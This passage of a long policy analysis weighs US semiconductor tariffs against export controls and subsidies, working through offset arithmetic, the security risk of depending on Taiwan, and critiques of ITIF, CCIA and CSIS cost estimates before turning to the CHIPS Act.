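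Crosignani and colleagues found that the controls push Chinese buyers towards Chinese suppliers. Listed companies lost American suppliers but replaced them with new Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers hardly changed. They also bought more from foreign suppliers outside the American rules. Chinese companies, for example, increased their purchases of ASML's lithography machines for years, until the Dutch government restricted those exports too. The Tax Policy Center has warned that charging companies for AI chip sales to China also gives China more reason to make its own.

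More Chinese capacity can hurt American makers of mature-node chips, such as Texas Instruments and GlobalFoundries. Once a company has built a fab, it will often accept low prices to keep it full, and Chinese state support can keep fabs running at prices that would bankrupt a private owner. If prices fall, a new American fab for the same kind of chip would earn less and may never be built. The 50% duty on Chinese chips protects American companies only in the US market, but Texas Instruments and GlobalFoundries also compete with Chinese fabs for customers abroad.

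It is hard to say how much the export controls contributed to the growth of Chinese mature-node production. China set up its national chip investment fund in 2014, well before the main American controls, and USTR blames the growth on government planning and support. The controls probably steered some of that money from advanced chips into older ones. If so, they did little harm to Lutnick's leading-edge target and may have helped it by holding back Chinese competitors. They are more likely to have hurt the American share of all chips, most of which are not leading-edge.

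## The case that tariffs bring factories home

Export controls give Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC a reason to invest outside China, but not to choose Arizona over South Korea or Taiwan. Supporters of a broad chip tariff think it would give them a reason to build in the United States. Howard Lutnick told CNBC on 2 September 2026 that companies that build in America would get relief and that the others should "expect to pay to enter the greatest market in the world", Yonhap reported.

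The argument for chip tariffs starts from the risk that a war or blockade could cut off supply from Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. American companies still buy there because they would bear only part of the damage from a cutoff. A tariff would make those chips more expensive to import, and it would give Washington something to bargain with, since foreign chipmakers want American customers. If companies that build in the United States get relief from the tariff, an American fab becomes the cheaper choice. Companies that expect the tariff will start building before it takes effect. Critics dispute every step, especially the last.

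### The danger of relying on Taiwan

Lutnick makes the security argument by asking, "if you can't make your own chips, how can you defend yourself?" He has also said that Taiwan, 80 miles from mainland China, makes 95% of the chips in American phones and cars. That can't be right for cars, which use mature-node chips from many countries, but it is close to Vice Premier Cheng's figure of almost 90% for advanced chips. Both of Lutnick's remarks appear in *America's Chip-for-Chip Tariff Policy* (2025), published by the Coalition for Prosperous America, a lobby group for domestic producers. It is the fullest case for a chip tariff from outside the government.

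In July 2022, before Trump's second term, Oren Cass argued for making chips at home to depend less on Taiwan and South Korea, according to Office of Rep. McCaul's *ICYMI* (2022). Cass is chief economist of the conservative think tank American Compass and a prominent defender of tariffs. At the time, though, he was urging Congress to pass subsidies.

Critics agree that dependence on Taiwan is dangerous but doubt that a tariff is the right response. New fabs in Japan or Germany would also reduce that dependence, and a tariff on chips from those countries makes them less attractive places to build. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents American chip companies, asked the Commerce Department for an agreement with friendly countries and larger domestic incentives instead of a "one-size-fits-all approach". An American fab may still need Korean memory and Taiwanese packaging,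 so it would not make the country self-sufficient.

Supporters mostly answer by asking for a wider tariff. Stewart (2025), of the think tank Silverado, told a congressional commission that reliance on foreign chips, including mature-node chips from China, is a primary threat to national security. The Coalition says that mature-node chips account for over 70% of the industry's capacity, and that losing them would paralyse the economy far faster than a shortage of advanced processors. This is a good reason to care about mature-node chips, and also a reason to doubt that Lutnick's leading-edge target measures safety, because the country could reach 40% of leading-edge output and still lack the mature-node chips it needs to build cars.

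### Why chip buyers do not pay for the risk

A company can know that its chip supply from Taiwan might be cut off and still have a financial reason to keep buying there. Suppose a phone maker buys a million Taiwanese chips a year at $100 each, and American ones would cost $120. Switching would cost it $20 million a year. If the chance of a cut-off is 2% a year and a cut-off would cost the company $600 million, its expected loss is $12 million a year, so it doesn't switch. But a cut-off might also cost its suppliers, its customers and the armed forces $900 million. The country's expected loss is then 2% of $1.5 billion, or $30 million a year, which is more than the cost of switching. A tariff above 20% would make the Taiwanese chips more expensive than the American ones, so the phone maker would switch, which is better for the country.

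The Coalition thinks buyers behave this way in practice. It says Apple, Dell and General Motors get most of their chips overseas, while American fabs owned by Intel, Texas Instruments, Micron and GlobalFoundries run below capacity for lack of customers. Its analyst Kenneth Rapoza added in *Trump's Chip Tariffs Must Be Strong, Comprehensive, and Loophole-Free* (2025) that Samsung had delayed a $44 billion fab in Texas, citing "no customers". That example was already out of date in September 2025, because Samsung had signed a $16.5 billion contract in July to make chips for Tesla there. Micron has not lacked buyers in 2026, because memory has been in short supply. The claim about weak demand seems more plausible for mature-node chips, where Chinese fabs compete on price.

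A tariff is also a crude way to make chip buyers pay for the risk of a war over Taiwan. If that were its purpose, the rate would be highest on Taiwanese chips and close to zero on German ones. Instead, the United States has promised Taiwanese companies duty-free quotas, while promising the European Union only a ceiling of 15%. Supporters can reply that the quotas reward Taiwanese companies for building American fabs, which reduces the risk directly. That is fair, but customers who buy from Taiwan within a quota still pay no tariff to account for the risk.

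### Leverage over chipmakers

The United States consumes about a quarter of the world's chips, and North American customers provide roughly three-quarters of TSMC's revenue, although many of their chips end up in products sold elsewhere. In Rapoza's summary, a company that wants to sell to Americans must invest in America. National Law Review similarly interprets the January proclamation as using duties to push foreign companies and governments to invest.

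Trump himself pointed out the main difficulty when he announced TSMC's $100 billion pledge in March 2025. He noted that the company would face a 25% tariff on chips it exported from Taiwan, and also said that Taiwan "pretty much has a monopoly on that market", according to CBS News' *Trump announces Taiwanese chip giant's $100 billion investment in U.S.* If Taiwan does have a monopoly, American customers can't buy elsewhere, and the seller has little reason to cut its price. A cloud company buying 100,000 processors at $30,000 each would then pay most of a $750 million tariff itself. Rhodium Group's *Trump Has a Bold Vision for Artificial Intelligence. Tariffs Could Wreck It* argues that a handful of companies can determine whether Trump's AI plans succeed, and that he will have to be creative with the tariffs if he wants those companies to deliver.

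The supporters' best reply is that tariff relief during construction solves much of this. If TSMC can import a large quota of chips tariff-free while it builds, American customers keep getting processors, and the tariff falls on chipmakers that refuse to invest. The tariff should also put more pressure on Samsung and SK Hynix than on TSMC, because American buyers can get memory from Micron as well. That pressure is weaker in a year like 2026, when all three memory makers can sell everything they make.

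### When the home factory is cheaper

A tariff makes an American chip cheaper than an imported one when the tariff rate is higher than the extra cost of making the chip in the United States, measured as a share of the import's pre-tariff price. If the import costs $100 before the tariff and the American chip costs 40% more, the American chip costs $140. A 25% tariff raises the import's price to $125, and buyers still choose the import. A 50% tariff raises it to $150, and they switch to the American chip.

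ChinaTalk's *Filling the Foundational Chip Gap* applies the same calculation to Chinese mature-node chips. If Chinese fabs charge half as much as American and allied ones, a 100% tariff is needed to equalize prices, since it raises the price of a $50 chip to $100. Estimates of how much more it costs to make chips in American fabs than in Taiwanese ones range from under 10% to about 50%, so whether a 25% tariff is enough depends on which estimate is right.

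A tariff gives companies a reason to move a step of production to the United States only if it exceeds the extra cost of doing that step there, which limits how much a tariff on finished chips can help fabs. For example, a $30,000 AI processor might contain $3,000 of Taiwanese logic silicon. A 25% tariff on the finished processor would be $7,500, a strong reason to package it in the United States. But a 25% tariff on the silicon alone would add only $750, while making the silicon in an American fab at 30% extra cost would add $900. The company would package in Arizona and keep buying wafers from Taiwan.

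An offset makes a tariff a much stronger incentive to produce chips at home. Under the one-to-one scheme that the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025, each chip a company makes at home also frees one import from duty. The company saves the tariff t twice, so making the chip at home is cheaper when its extra cost c is less than 2t. If each home-made chip frees m imports, c must be less than (1 + m) × t. Taiwan's terms for finished fabs set m at 1.5, so a 25% tariff would make home production cheaper as long as the extra cost is below 62.5%. At the 15% rate that Cheng described for imports above the quota, the limit is 37.5%.

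The table shows the cost of supplying Americans with 100 chips when P is $100, c is 40% and t is 25%:

| Chips made in the US | Total cost, no offset | Total cost, one-to-one offset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $12,500 | $12,500 |
| 25 | $12,875 | $12,250 |
| 50 | $13,250 | $12,000 |
| 75 | $13,625 | $13,000 |
| 100 | $14,000 | $14,000 |

The company's cheapest choice is to import everything without the offset, and to make exactly half its chips at home with it, because any further American chip costs $40 more and saves no duty. That share matches Lutnick's 50%. A tariff without an offset has no such limit, but it needs a higher rate to bring any production home.

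The Coalition wants a 100% tariff with a one-to-one offset, which on this formula would justify building factories even if American chips cost almost three times as much. It estimates that over five years the policy would raise $230 billion in revenue and bring $153 billion of investment. It assumes that imports are $90 billion a year, including chips inside finished goods, and that 15% of the tariff base escapes the tariff. It also assumes that credits for companies that are building cover 60% of imports in the first year and ten points less each year after that. Over five years, taxed imports add up to $270 billion and credited imports to $180 billion, and subtracting 15% from each gives the Coalition's two estimates.

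The investment figure is therefore just the value of the imports that receive credits. The model assumes, but can't show, that companies would invest a dollar for each dollar of credit. It also assumes that importers keep buying the same quantity at double the price. The Coalition adds the two figures and describes the total as almost $400 billion of activity "redirected" to the United States, but the $230 billion comes from chips that companies kept importing. At TSMC's Arizona prices, $153 billion would buy about seven fabs, while the Coalition itself puts the cost of Lutnick's 40% goal at more than $500 billion.

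Supporters also worry that companies will avoid a chip tariff by importing chips inside finished products. The Coalition estimates that imports supply 69% of the chips Americans use if one counts only chips imported on their own, and 83% if one adds those inside phones, cars and machines. It proposed taxing the chip content of these products under Section 232 and the rest of their value under IEEPA. The Supreme Court has since ruled out the IEEPA tariff, but taxing the chip content alone would close the loophole.

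### Whether companies believe the threat

Supporters see the threat of tariffs as the cheapest part of the policy. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Remarks by Secretary Lutnick on TSMC Investment Announcement*, Lutnick said the Biden administration gave TSMC about 10% of the money for its $65 billion project. In March 2025 TSMC pledged another $100 billion without a new grant, and Lutnick said it did so because building in the United States would let it avoid tariffs. The kind of chip tariff he had in mind did not exist then and does not exist now. If he is right, the threat brought in the investment at no cost to the Treasury. But TSMC had other reasons to expand, and the Associated Press reported in *Trump highlights jobs tied to AI boom in Arizona* (2026) that the company first bought land in Arizona in 2020.

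TSMC at least took the possibility of a tariff seriously in 2025. It asked the Commerce Department for "realistic adjustment times" for companies that had already committed to American production, according to Wccftech's *Intel, Qualcomm, Micron Urge Trump Administration To Exempt Chip Materials From Tariffs*. It also warned that import tariffs would make it harder to finish its Arizona projects on schedule, according to Fortune's *Trump's chip tariff threat sparks pushback from auto industry to tech* (2025).

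The threat has had time to weaken since then. Trump has spoken of tariffs of 100% and even 300%, but he has imposed only a 25% tariff on a few processors and exempted most uses of them. Higher or broader tariffs would hurt the AI companies he wants to help, so a chipmaker could reasonably conclude that he won't impose them.

Supporters can reply that the exemptions are temporary and allow data centres to keep growing until American fabs can supply them. Trump did impose the polysilicon tariff four months after he signed it, so chipmakers can't assume he will always back down.

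A harder problem is that the tariff may not last. By C.C. Wei's estimate, a fab started now will reach full output only after Trump leaves office in January 2029. The company will sell nearly all of the fab's output under other presidents, any of whom could end a Section 232 tariff by proclamation. Its decision therefore depends on the tariff it expects over the fab's life. If it estimates that the tariff has a chance q of applying in a typical year, then with a one-to-one offset it should build when the extra cost c is less than 2 × q × t, where t is the tariff rate. If the extra cost is 30%, q has to be above 60% with a 25% tariff, but only above 15% with a 100% tariff. This is the best argument for a very high rate, though a higher rate would do more damage and a president would be less likely to keep it.

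Supporters have some evidence that a chip tariff can outlast the president who imposed it, since Biden kept Trump's Section 301 duty on Chinese chips and then doubled it. But both parties wanted to be tough on China, and a tariff on Taiwanese processors would face much stronger opposition, starting with the American companies that buy them.

Relief during construction is a better answer, because the company gets it while Trump is still in office. If a 25% tariff on all chips began in January 2027, the Taiwanese company in the earlier example, which has unusually large American sales, would save about $16 billion through its quota by the end of Trump's term. The savings would equal 18% of the cost of its fabs, a larger share than TSMC's Biden-era grant covered, and the next president couldn't easily take them back.

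But early relief rewards companies for starting, and some supporters think this is the weakest part of the plan. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Trump Should Close All Loopholes on Semiconductor Tariffs* (2025) welcomes chip tariffs but warns that a company could escape them with promises it never keeps. The op-ed, published in the Washington Examiner, accuses Apple of repackaging its investment pledges for three administrations since 2017. The Coalition would make companies that break their pledges repay all the tariffs they avoided, with interest. But most of the deadlines would fall after January 2029, so the repayments, like the tariff, would depend on the next president.

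Congress could fix this by writing the tariff and the repayment rules into law. The Weekly Sift's *What to Learn (and not Learn) from Trump's Tariff Blunders* (2025), a blog post discussing Cass's ideas, argues that tariffs should change long-term behaviour, so companies need to know the rates two or three years ahead. It recommends raising tariffs gradually, as part of a coherent strategy, and getting Congress to pass them. As of 6 December 2026, the administration had not announced a schedule for its next chip tariff or secured a law.

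## The case that chip tariffs raise costs and deter building

Most opponents of a broad chip tariff want more American fabs too. They object that American buyers would start paying the tariff immediately, years before new fabs open, and that it could make those fabs more expensive to build. Buyers could not avoid the tariff by switching to American suppliers, because the United States makes only about 12% of the world's chips, according to *Section 232 Semiconductor Tariffs Could Undermine US Economic Growth* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank.

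Nearly everyone who makes this case has a stake in it. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) represents some of the largest buyers of AI servers, including Amazon, Google and Meta. Jason Oxman, whose trade association represents 80 technology companies, asked Congress to keep any trade action on chips "narrowly targeted". ITIF calls itself independent but takes donations from technology companies. Economists at CSIS reached similar conclusions in a brief that CCIA paid for.

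Research from outside the chip industry supports the claim that Americans would pay most of the tariff. In slides published by Brookings (2025), economists estimated that a 10% tariff in 2025 raised the price importers paid, including the duty, by 9%, so foreign sellers absorbed only a tenth of the tariff. The estimate covers all goods, and chip sellers may have less reason to cut prices when supply is short. Memory prices rose 90% in the first quarter of 2026, as ITIF points out, and a tariff would come on top of that increase.

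### A laptop assembled in America

About 80% of the chips the United States imports arrive inside other goods, according to CSIS's *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout*. A tariff on bare chips does not apply to these, so it encourages companies to assemble goods abroad, as it does with servers.

Suppose a laptop contains $300 of chips and $350 of other parts, all made abroad. Assembly costs $50 in Asia and $80 in the United States. These are the costs of the finished laptop, with invented prices:

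| Tariff | Assembled abroad | Assembled in the US |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $700 | $730 |
| 25% on bare chips | $700 | $805 |
| 25% on bare chips and on the chips inside laptops | $775 | $805 |
| 25% on bare chips and on the full value of laptops | $875 | $805 |

A tariff on bare chips alone widens the American laptop factory's cost disadvantage from $30 to $105. Its owner might well move assembly to Mexico or Vietnam, and would be no more likely to buy chips from an American fab there. Taxing the chips inside imported laptops as well brings the gap back to $30. The chips come from Asia in every row, and American assembly is cheapest only if the tariff covers the whole laptop. The cheapest laptop then costs $105 more than before, in exchange for $80 of assembly work.

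The January tariff doesn't do this to laptops, because it covers so few chips. But the Section 301 duties that USTR proposed in November would do it on a small scale. *301草案細節曝光 AI伺服器擬豁免* (羅, 2026) reports that the proposal excludes finished laptops, servers and chips from Taiwan, but excludes computer power supplies, batteries and fans only if they are for civil aircraft. If those parts account for $60 of the laptop's cost, an American assembler that buys them from Taiwan would pay $9 in duty at the proposed 15% rate, or $15 at the alternative rate of 25%. An importer of the finished Taiwanese laptop would pay none. USTR is taking written comments until 5 January 2027 and starts hearings on 25 January, so it may still fix this.

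AI servers are an extreme case because, according to a chip-industry report covered by I-Connect007, chips account for more than 95% of the value of a leading rack's contents. On a rack with $3 million of contents, a 25% tariff on bare chips would cost an American assembler over $700,000 and a foreign one nothing. The administration seems to understand the problem, since the second phase of tariffs it was considering in August would also cover finished products.

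### Taxing the chips inside a product

The obvious remedy, a tariff on chip content (the third row of the table), is fair to American assemblers but hard to run. A modern car contains between 1,000 and 3,000 chips, by ITIF's count. The carmaker buys many of them inside finished modules, such as brake controllers, and may know only the price of each module. To declare the chip content correctly, it would have to ask the module makers, which might have to ask their own suppliers, and some of these companies would regard the answer as a trade secret.

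The importer would also need to know where each chip was made, because the United States has promised different terms to Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the European Union. If a car holds 2,000 chips worth 50 cents each, a 25% duty comes to $250, or 12.5 cents a chip. Tracing a chip through three companies could easily cost more than that.

Importers would also have a reason to understate the chips' share of a product's value. A laptop maker that values its chips at $250 instead of $300 would save $12.50 on every machine, and a customs officer couldn't detect the difference by inspecting the laptop. This hardly matters for AI servers, since chips make up almost all of their value.

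The government could avoid the tracing by applying the tariff to a fixed share of each product's price, say 40% for a laptop. But a laptop maker that switched to American chips would then pay the same tariff, unless it could claim a deduction by proving where its chips came from, which would require tracing again. The tariffs on steel, aluminium and copper raise similar questions for products that contain metal, and CSIS notes that in April 2026 the administration changed the scope of these tariffs and how they are calculated.

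### What duties add to the cost of a fab

A chip tariff is supposed to make an American fab more profitable, but the national-security finding behind it also covers the machines used in the fab. If Trump put a tariff on those machines, the fab would lose part of that benefit.

TSMC's first Arizona fabs cost roughly $22 billion each. American companies have about 41% of the world market for chipmaking equipment, by Oxman's figure. If a fab spent $15 billion on machines and bought in the same proportion, it would import about $8.9 billion worth. A 25% tariff on those imports would add $2.2 billion, or 10%, to the cost of the fab. This estimate is rough, because American toolmakers build some machines abroad and rely on foreign mirrors and magnets for the ones they build at home.

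A 10% increase in the cost of a fab is large. According to CSIS, a standard fab for older logic chips already costs about 10% more to build in the United States than in Taiwan after existing subsidies, so a tariff on tools could double that gap. The duty would also take years to recover. A fab that makes 24,000 wafers a month, at a hypothetical $10,000 a wafer, sells about $2.9 billion of chips a year. If a 25% chip tariff let its owner charge 25% more, the extra revenue would be about $720 million a year, and recovering the duty on the machines would take three years of it.

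Duties on building materials matter much less. The tariffs on steel, aluminium and copper are 50%, and ABI Research's *Semiconductor Exemptions Limit "Pain" but Supply Chain Will Still Be Hit* warned that tariffs threatened TSMC's and Intel's American projects by raising construction costs. But even if $300 million of a fab's steel, pipes and cooling equipment faced the full 50% tariff, the duty would be $150 million, less than 1% of the fab's total cost. The new polysilicon tariff would cost even less. If its 15% rate applied to every silicon wafer from Taiwan, the duty would be about $38 million a year, spread over every American chipmaker that buys them.

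Trump could still exempt chipmaking equipment from the second phase, much as the polysilicon tariff already exempts some equipment for new American plants. This part of the critics' case is therefore about how the tariff is designed, and a government that wants fabs has good reason to heed it.

### Waiting for the rules to settle

A fab is an irreversible investment. Economists have long argued that when the rules may change, companies are often better off delaying such investments, even ones that look profitable today.

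Suppose a fab would earn its owner $6 billion over its life if a broad chip tariff lasts, and lose $4 billion if the next president removes it. At even odds, building now is worth $1 billion on average. If the company waits for the next president's decision, it builds only if the tariff survives. Waiting is worth $3 billion on average, or $2 billion if the delay costs a third of the profit. Because waiting is worth more, the tariff delays the construction it was meant to encourage.

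Supporters can answer that duty-free quotas during construction change this calculation. If the quotas were worth more than $1 billion to this company, and it could get them only by starting now, it would start now. That is a good argument for generous early relief, provided companies know what the relief will be. In late 2026 they didn't, because the tariff offset programme was still undefined. TechSpot's *New US tariffs threaten to make PCs, game consoles, and data centers* reports that critics told Politico the duty-free allowances under discussion were far too small and the phase-in too short. It also reports lobbyists' estimate that real results would take five years or more.

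Oxman told Congress that companies need certainty before they commit to a fab. He was asking for a longer-lasting tax credit, but the reasoning applies equally to tariffs. Uncertainty has not stopped every chipmaker from committing more money, since TSMC raised its Arizona pledge twice in 2026. It may weigh more on smaller chipmakers, which are less able to absorb the loss from a wrong guess and have less chance of negotiating their own terms with the Commerce Department.

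### ITIF's model of a tariff on all chips

ITIF's *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* (2026) estimates what a blanket tariff would do to the whole economy. For a rate of 25%, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The average duty on chips rises by 22.6 percentage points, from 2.4%.
2. ITIF treats this as a 22.6% rise in the price of information and communications technology (ICT), such as computers and phones.
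3. For every 1% rise in price, buyers purchase 1.15% less, so purchases fall by 26%.
4. ITIF applies the 26% to the $48.1 billion of chips imported in 2025, which gives a fall of $12.5 billion.
5. That is 3.2% of the country's stock of ICT equipment, which ITIF puts at $396 billion.
6. Each 1% fall in the stock lowers GDP by 0.06%, so GDP is 0.19% lower in the first year.

ITIF estimates a loss of $170 a person in the first year and $1.6 trillion in total over ten years, equal to 3.9% of a year's GDP. A 10% tariff would cost $497 billion over the same ten years, and a 50% tariff would cost $12,825 a person.

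The second step strongly affects the result, and it overstates the price rise. A 25% tariff on the chips in the example laptop adds $75 to a $700 machine, or 11%. Using 11% instead of 22.6% would reduce the first-year loss to about 0.09% of GDP. The fourth step understates the loss, because Americans spend far more on computers and phones than the $48.1 billion they spend on imported bare chips. The fifth overstates it, because ITIF derived the $396 billion from manufacturers' equipment alone, and the economy as a whole has much more. Because the errors run in both directions, the result is little more than an order-of-magnitude estimate.

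ITIF projects that the stock of ICT equipment would shrink by 13.8% in the first year, but most of that decline is not due to the tariff. The figure can be reproduced exactly by assuming that 22.8% of the old stock ($90 billion) wears out and that the only new equipment is the $36 billion of chips Americans still import. With the full $48 billion of imports and no tariff, the same calculation still gives a 10.7% decline.

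The long-run estimates have also fallen. ITIF's *US Semiconductor Tariffs Could Reduce GDP Growth* (2025) estimated that a 25% tariff would slow growth by 0.76% by its tenth year, compared with 0.60% in the 2026 version. For a 50% tariff, the estimate fell from 2.56% in ITIF's *Short-Circuited* (2025) to 1.94%. The 2025 work also found that the government would be more than $165 billion worse off after ten years, because slower growth would reduce income and consumption taxes by more than the duties collected.

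### CCIA's estimate for data centres

*Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (CCIA, 2026) gives the best-known estimate in this debate. It estimates that the U.S. would lose $90 billion a year if the second phase dropped the data-centre exemption and put a 25% tariff on chips and servers.

CCIA calculates that a 25% tariff directly adds 15.6% to the cost of a data centre, because computing equipment makes up 78% of data-centre spending and about 80% of that equipment is imported (78% × 80% × 25%). The 80% is the midpoint of a World Trade Organization range of 70% to 90%, which would put the added cost between 13.7% and 17.6%.

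The estimate depends far more on how many projects the tax would stop. CCIA divides planned spending among three kinds of builder and assumes a share of each that companies would cancel, move abroad or delay beyond 2030. It assumes 10% for the large cloud companies, which do 60% of the building and pay with their own cash. It assumes 40% for developers that rely on debt, which do 30% of the building, and 20% for the rest. Together these come to 20% of the $2.25 trillion planned for 2026 to 2030, or $450 billion. That is $90 billion a year, which CCIA also counts as the annual loss of GDP, about 0.29%. CCIA then uses a standard rule of thumb linking output to unemployment to estimate a loss of 243,000 jobs.

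CCIA explains these shares but did not measure them. It says the tax would use up roughly all of an indebted developer's profit cushion. For example, a data centre might cost $100 million, with $70 million of it borrowed at 8%, and earn $10.1 million a year before interest. Its owners would make 15% a year on their own money. If the cost rose by 15.6% and they borrowed the same proportion, they would make about 10.5%. Only some investors would abandon the project at that return. If only 20% of the debt-funded projects fell through, the total would drop from $450 billion to $315 billion. But a 20% fall in building after a 15.6% rise in cost is in line with published estimates of how buyers of ICT goods respond to prices, so CCIA's total is not outlandish.

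Other choices by CCIA push the figure up. It counts a data centre that opens in 2031 instead of 2030 as a complete loss, and its job figure assumes that the builders find no other work. It also applies 25% to all imports, although Washington has promised some partners better terms. At the European Union's 15% ceiling, the tax on data centres would be 9.4%.

CCIA worked out milder versions itself:

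| Tariff on data-centre equipment | Added cost of a data centre | GDP loss a year | Jobs at risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% on chips and servers | 15.6% | $90 billion | 243,000 |
| 10% on chips and servers | 6.2% | $45 billion | 122,000 |
| 25%, servers exempt | 4.7% | $36 billion | 98,000 |
| 10%, servers exempt | 1.9% | $16 billion | 43,000 |

The estimate doubled in October. CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) estimates that $180 billion a year, 474,000 jobs and about $900 billion of investment are at risk between 2027 and 2031. The 15.6% tax is the same as in June, and the estimate rose mainly because companies plan to spend more. If CCIA still expects a fifth of that spending to be lost, the planned total must now be about $4.5 trillion over five years. The estimate will therefore keep rising if the AI boom continues, and would fall if it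 faded.

CCIA also argued in October that chips and other computing equipment are in short supply, which fits poorly with its model. If data centres are waiting for memory and processors, supply limits how many get built, and a tariff would raise costs more than it reduced construction.

### Estimates that allow for relief

CSIS estimates that a 100% tariff on all chips and products containing them would add $1.4 trillion to a $2.7 trillion programme of data-centre building. That is the cost of every chip in the programme, but CSIS puts the imported share at 60%, which would reduce the extra cost to about $860 billion. If companies that commit to American manufacturing are exempt, however, CSIS expects the tariff to "add minimal cost", because Apple, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC have all made such commitments.

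The American Action Forum's *A Semi-semiconductor Tariff* estimates that a flat 25% tariff would cost American buyers $31 billion a year, after offsets that it doesn't specify. The forum is a centre-right think tank with no obvious stake in chips. Its estimate starts from about $241 billion of imported chips and related components in 2025, five times ITIF's total, which shows how much the figure depends on what counts as a chip. Applying the promised country ceilings, and letting in half of Taiwan's chips free with a 10% tariff on the rest, would lower the cost to $10 billion. Exemptions for particular uses would lower it further, to between $3 billion and $8 billion.

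These estimates are a better guide to a broad tariff with generous relief than to the January tariff, which the think tank presents them as describing. The January tariff covers only a few processors and, unlike the calculation, makes no allowance for North American free trade. The estimates also count what buyers pay, but much of that money goes to the Treasury as revenue, so the loss to the country would be smaller. CCIA's figure instead measures lost investment and output.

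### What supporters reply

Supporters of the tariff say these models estimate its costs but put no value on having chips if Taiwan is cut off. That is a fair criticism. Suppose the chance of a cut-off is 2% a year, and the fabs that a tariff brings would prevent a quarter of the damage. To justify a cost of $90 billion a year, a cut-off would have to cause $18 trillion of damage, more than half of annual US GDP. To justify $10 billion a year, it would have to cause $2 trillion, or about 6% of GDP. The security argument therefore justifies a tariff with a lot of relief much more easily than one without. Even then, buyers start paying at once, while the fabs provide no protection until they open.

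The other reply is that tariff relief for companies that build in the United States would remove most of the cost. The CSIS brief largely supports this, although CCIA paid for it. White House spokesman Kush Desai answered the industry's warnings in August by citing the "hundreds of billions of dollars" of investment that he said Trump's policies had already secured, according to Baxtel's *Trump Admin Considers Semiconductor Tariffs On Data Center Servers*.

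Critics can reply that if the tariff costs little because the big companies have already promised enough to escape it, it gives those companies little reason to promise more. To change anything, relief has to depend on new production, and then companies that fall short will pay, along with their customers. Lutnick's idea of tying duty-free volumes to American output involves that trade-off, which is presumably why the industry is arguing about the size of the allowances.

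As a compromise, CSIS proposes keeping the exemption for data centres for five years, then phasing in tariffs as American capacity reaches set milestones, measured in wafers a month. This would spare buyers the tariff until they had another source of chips. But a foreign chipmaker that built in Arizona would help trigger a tariff on its own imports, so it would still need a quota like Taiwan's to make building worthwhile.

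## The case for subsidies and tax credits instead

A tariff closes the cost gap between foreign and American chips by making foreign chips more expensive. The government could instead close it by paying part of the cost of American chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association and the technology trade group led by Jason Oxman prefer this approach, unsurprisingly, since many of their members would receive the money. But there is also a good economic argument for it.

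Suppose Americans buy 1,000 chips at $100 each, and an American fab could make 200 of them at $130. A subsidy of $30 a chip brings those 200 home for $6,000. A 30% tariff does the same, but it raises the price of all 1,000 chips, so buyers pay $30,000 more. The Treasury collects $24,000 of that on the 800 chips still imported, so the country doesn't lose the whole sum, but American server makers would pay $130 for chips that their foreign rivals get for $100. A tariff also does nothing for an American fab's exports, and Oxman told Congress that American chip companies made about three-quarters of their 2023 sales abroad.

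### How much more an American fab costs

The best-known estimate comes from Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues (2020), in *Government Incentives and US Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a study by Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the Semiconductor Industry Association. They added up the cost of building a fab and running it for ten years, then subtracted government support. An advanced logic fab cost about $20 billion to build and $10 billion to run, averaged across countries. After support, a new American fab cost about 30% more than one in Taiwan, South Korea or Singapore, and 37% to 50% more than one in China. They split the gap like this:

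| Cause | Share of the gap | How the countries differ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government support | 40% to 70% | Covers 10–15% of ten-year costs in the US, 25–30% in Taiwan and South Korea, 30–40% in China |
| Labour and utilities | 15% to 40% | US labour costs 40% more than in Taiwan and up to twice as much as in China |
| Construction and other capital costs | 15% to 20% | Machines cost about the same everywhere, buildings don't |

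Without any government support, an American fab would cost roughly 9% to 18% more than a Taiwanese one. *The Chip Insider*, published by the chip research firm TechInsights, reports that TSMC spends less than 10% more to process a wafer in Arizona than in Taiwan. American labour is far more expensive, but labour makes up under 2% of the cost of a wafer, while equipment makes up well over two-thirds.

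Digital Citizen's *TSMC Says US Chip Fabs Cost Up to Five Times More* reports that building in the United States costs four to five times as much as in Taiwan. When TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, used that multiple in January 2023, he was referring only to buildings and facilities, not machines. If a Taiwanese fab had $15 billion of machines in a $1.5 billion building, the American version would cost $21 billion to $22.5 billion, or 27% to 36% more.

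TSMC doesn't publish its cost per wafer, but its profit margins allow a rough estimate. In October 2025 TSMC (2025) said that its overseas fabs still cost more to run, but that it now expected them to lower that year's gross margin by one to two percentage points, down from its earlier forecast of two to three. Suppose new overseas fabs brought in a tenth of revenue and lowered the overall margin by three points, in line with the company's longer-term forecast. Their own margin would then be 30 points lower than in Taiwan, so a wafer that sells for $100 and costs $30 to make in Taiwan would cost $60 to make overseas.

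The gap of under 10% and TSMC's margin appear to conflict because they measure different things. TechInsights compares the cost of the same wafer in two working fabs, while TSMC's margin reflects new fabs in several countries that bear the full cost of their machines before they run at full capacity. Some of the extra cost should disappear as each fab reaches capacity, though TSMC keeps adding new ones.

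Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, called the American push for more chipmaking "a very expensive exercise in futility". He had reason to be wary. TSMC opened a fab in Washington state in the 1990s, and its margins stayed 20% to 25% below Taiwan's on identical products, according to Patel, Lee and Koch (2025), in *TSMC Overseas Fabs*. They also report that most of TSMC's raw material suppliers had not yet set up in Arizona. Subsidies for fabs don't speed up American permits, which they report take about twice as long as Taiwanese ones.

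### The CHIPS Act and the tax credit

Congress passed the CHIPS Act in 2022 with $52.7 billion of funding, including $39 billion for manufacturing and $11 billion for research. The Commerce Department chooses which projects get manufacturing grants and pays companies in stages as they reach agreed milestones. The department received 92 full applications for its main programme and had made 19 awards by January 2025, worth $30.7 billion in grants, according to *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act* (Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen, 2025). Intel got the largest grant, $7.9 billion. TSMC got a $6.6 billion grant and $5 billion in loans.

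The act also created a tax credit that any company building a chip or chip-equipment factory can claim. It was worth 25% of the qualifying investment, which excludes land and offices. Trump's tax law of July 2025 raised the credit to 35% for buildings and machines that companies put into use from 2026. Companies that owe too little tax to use the credit can take it as cash.

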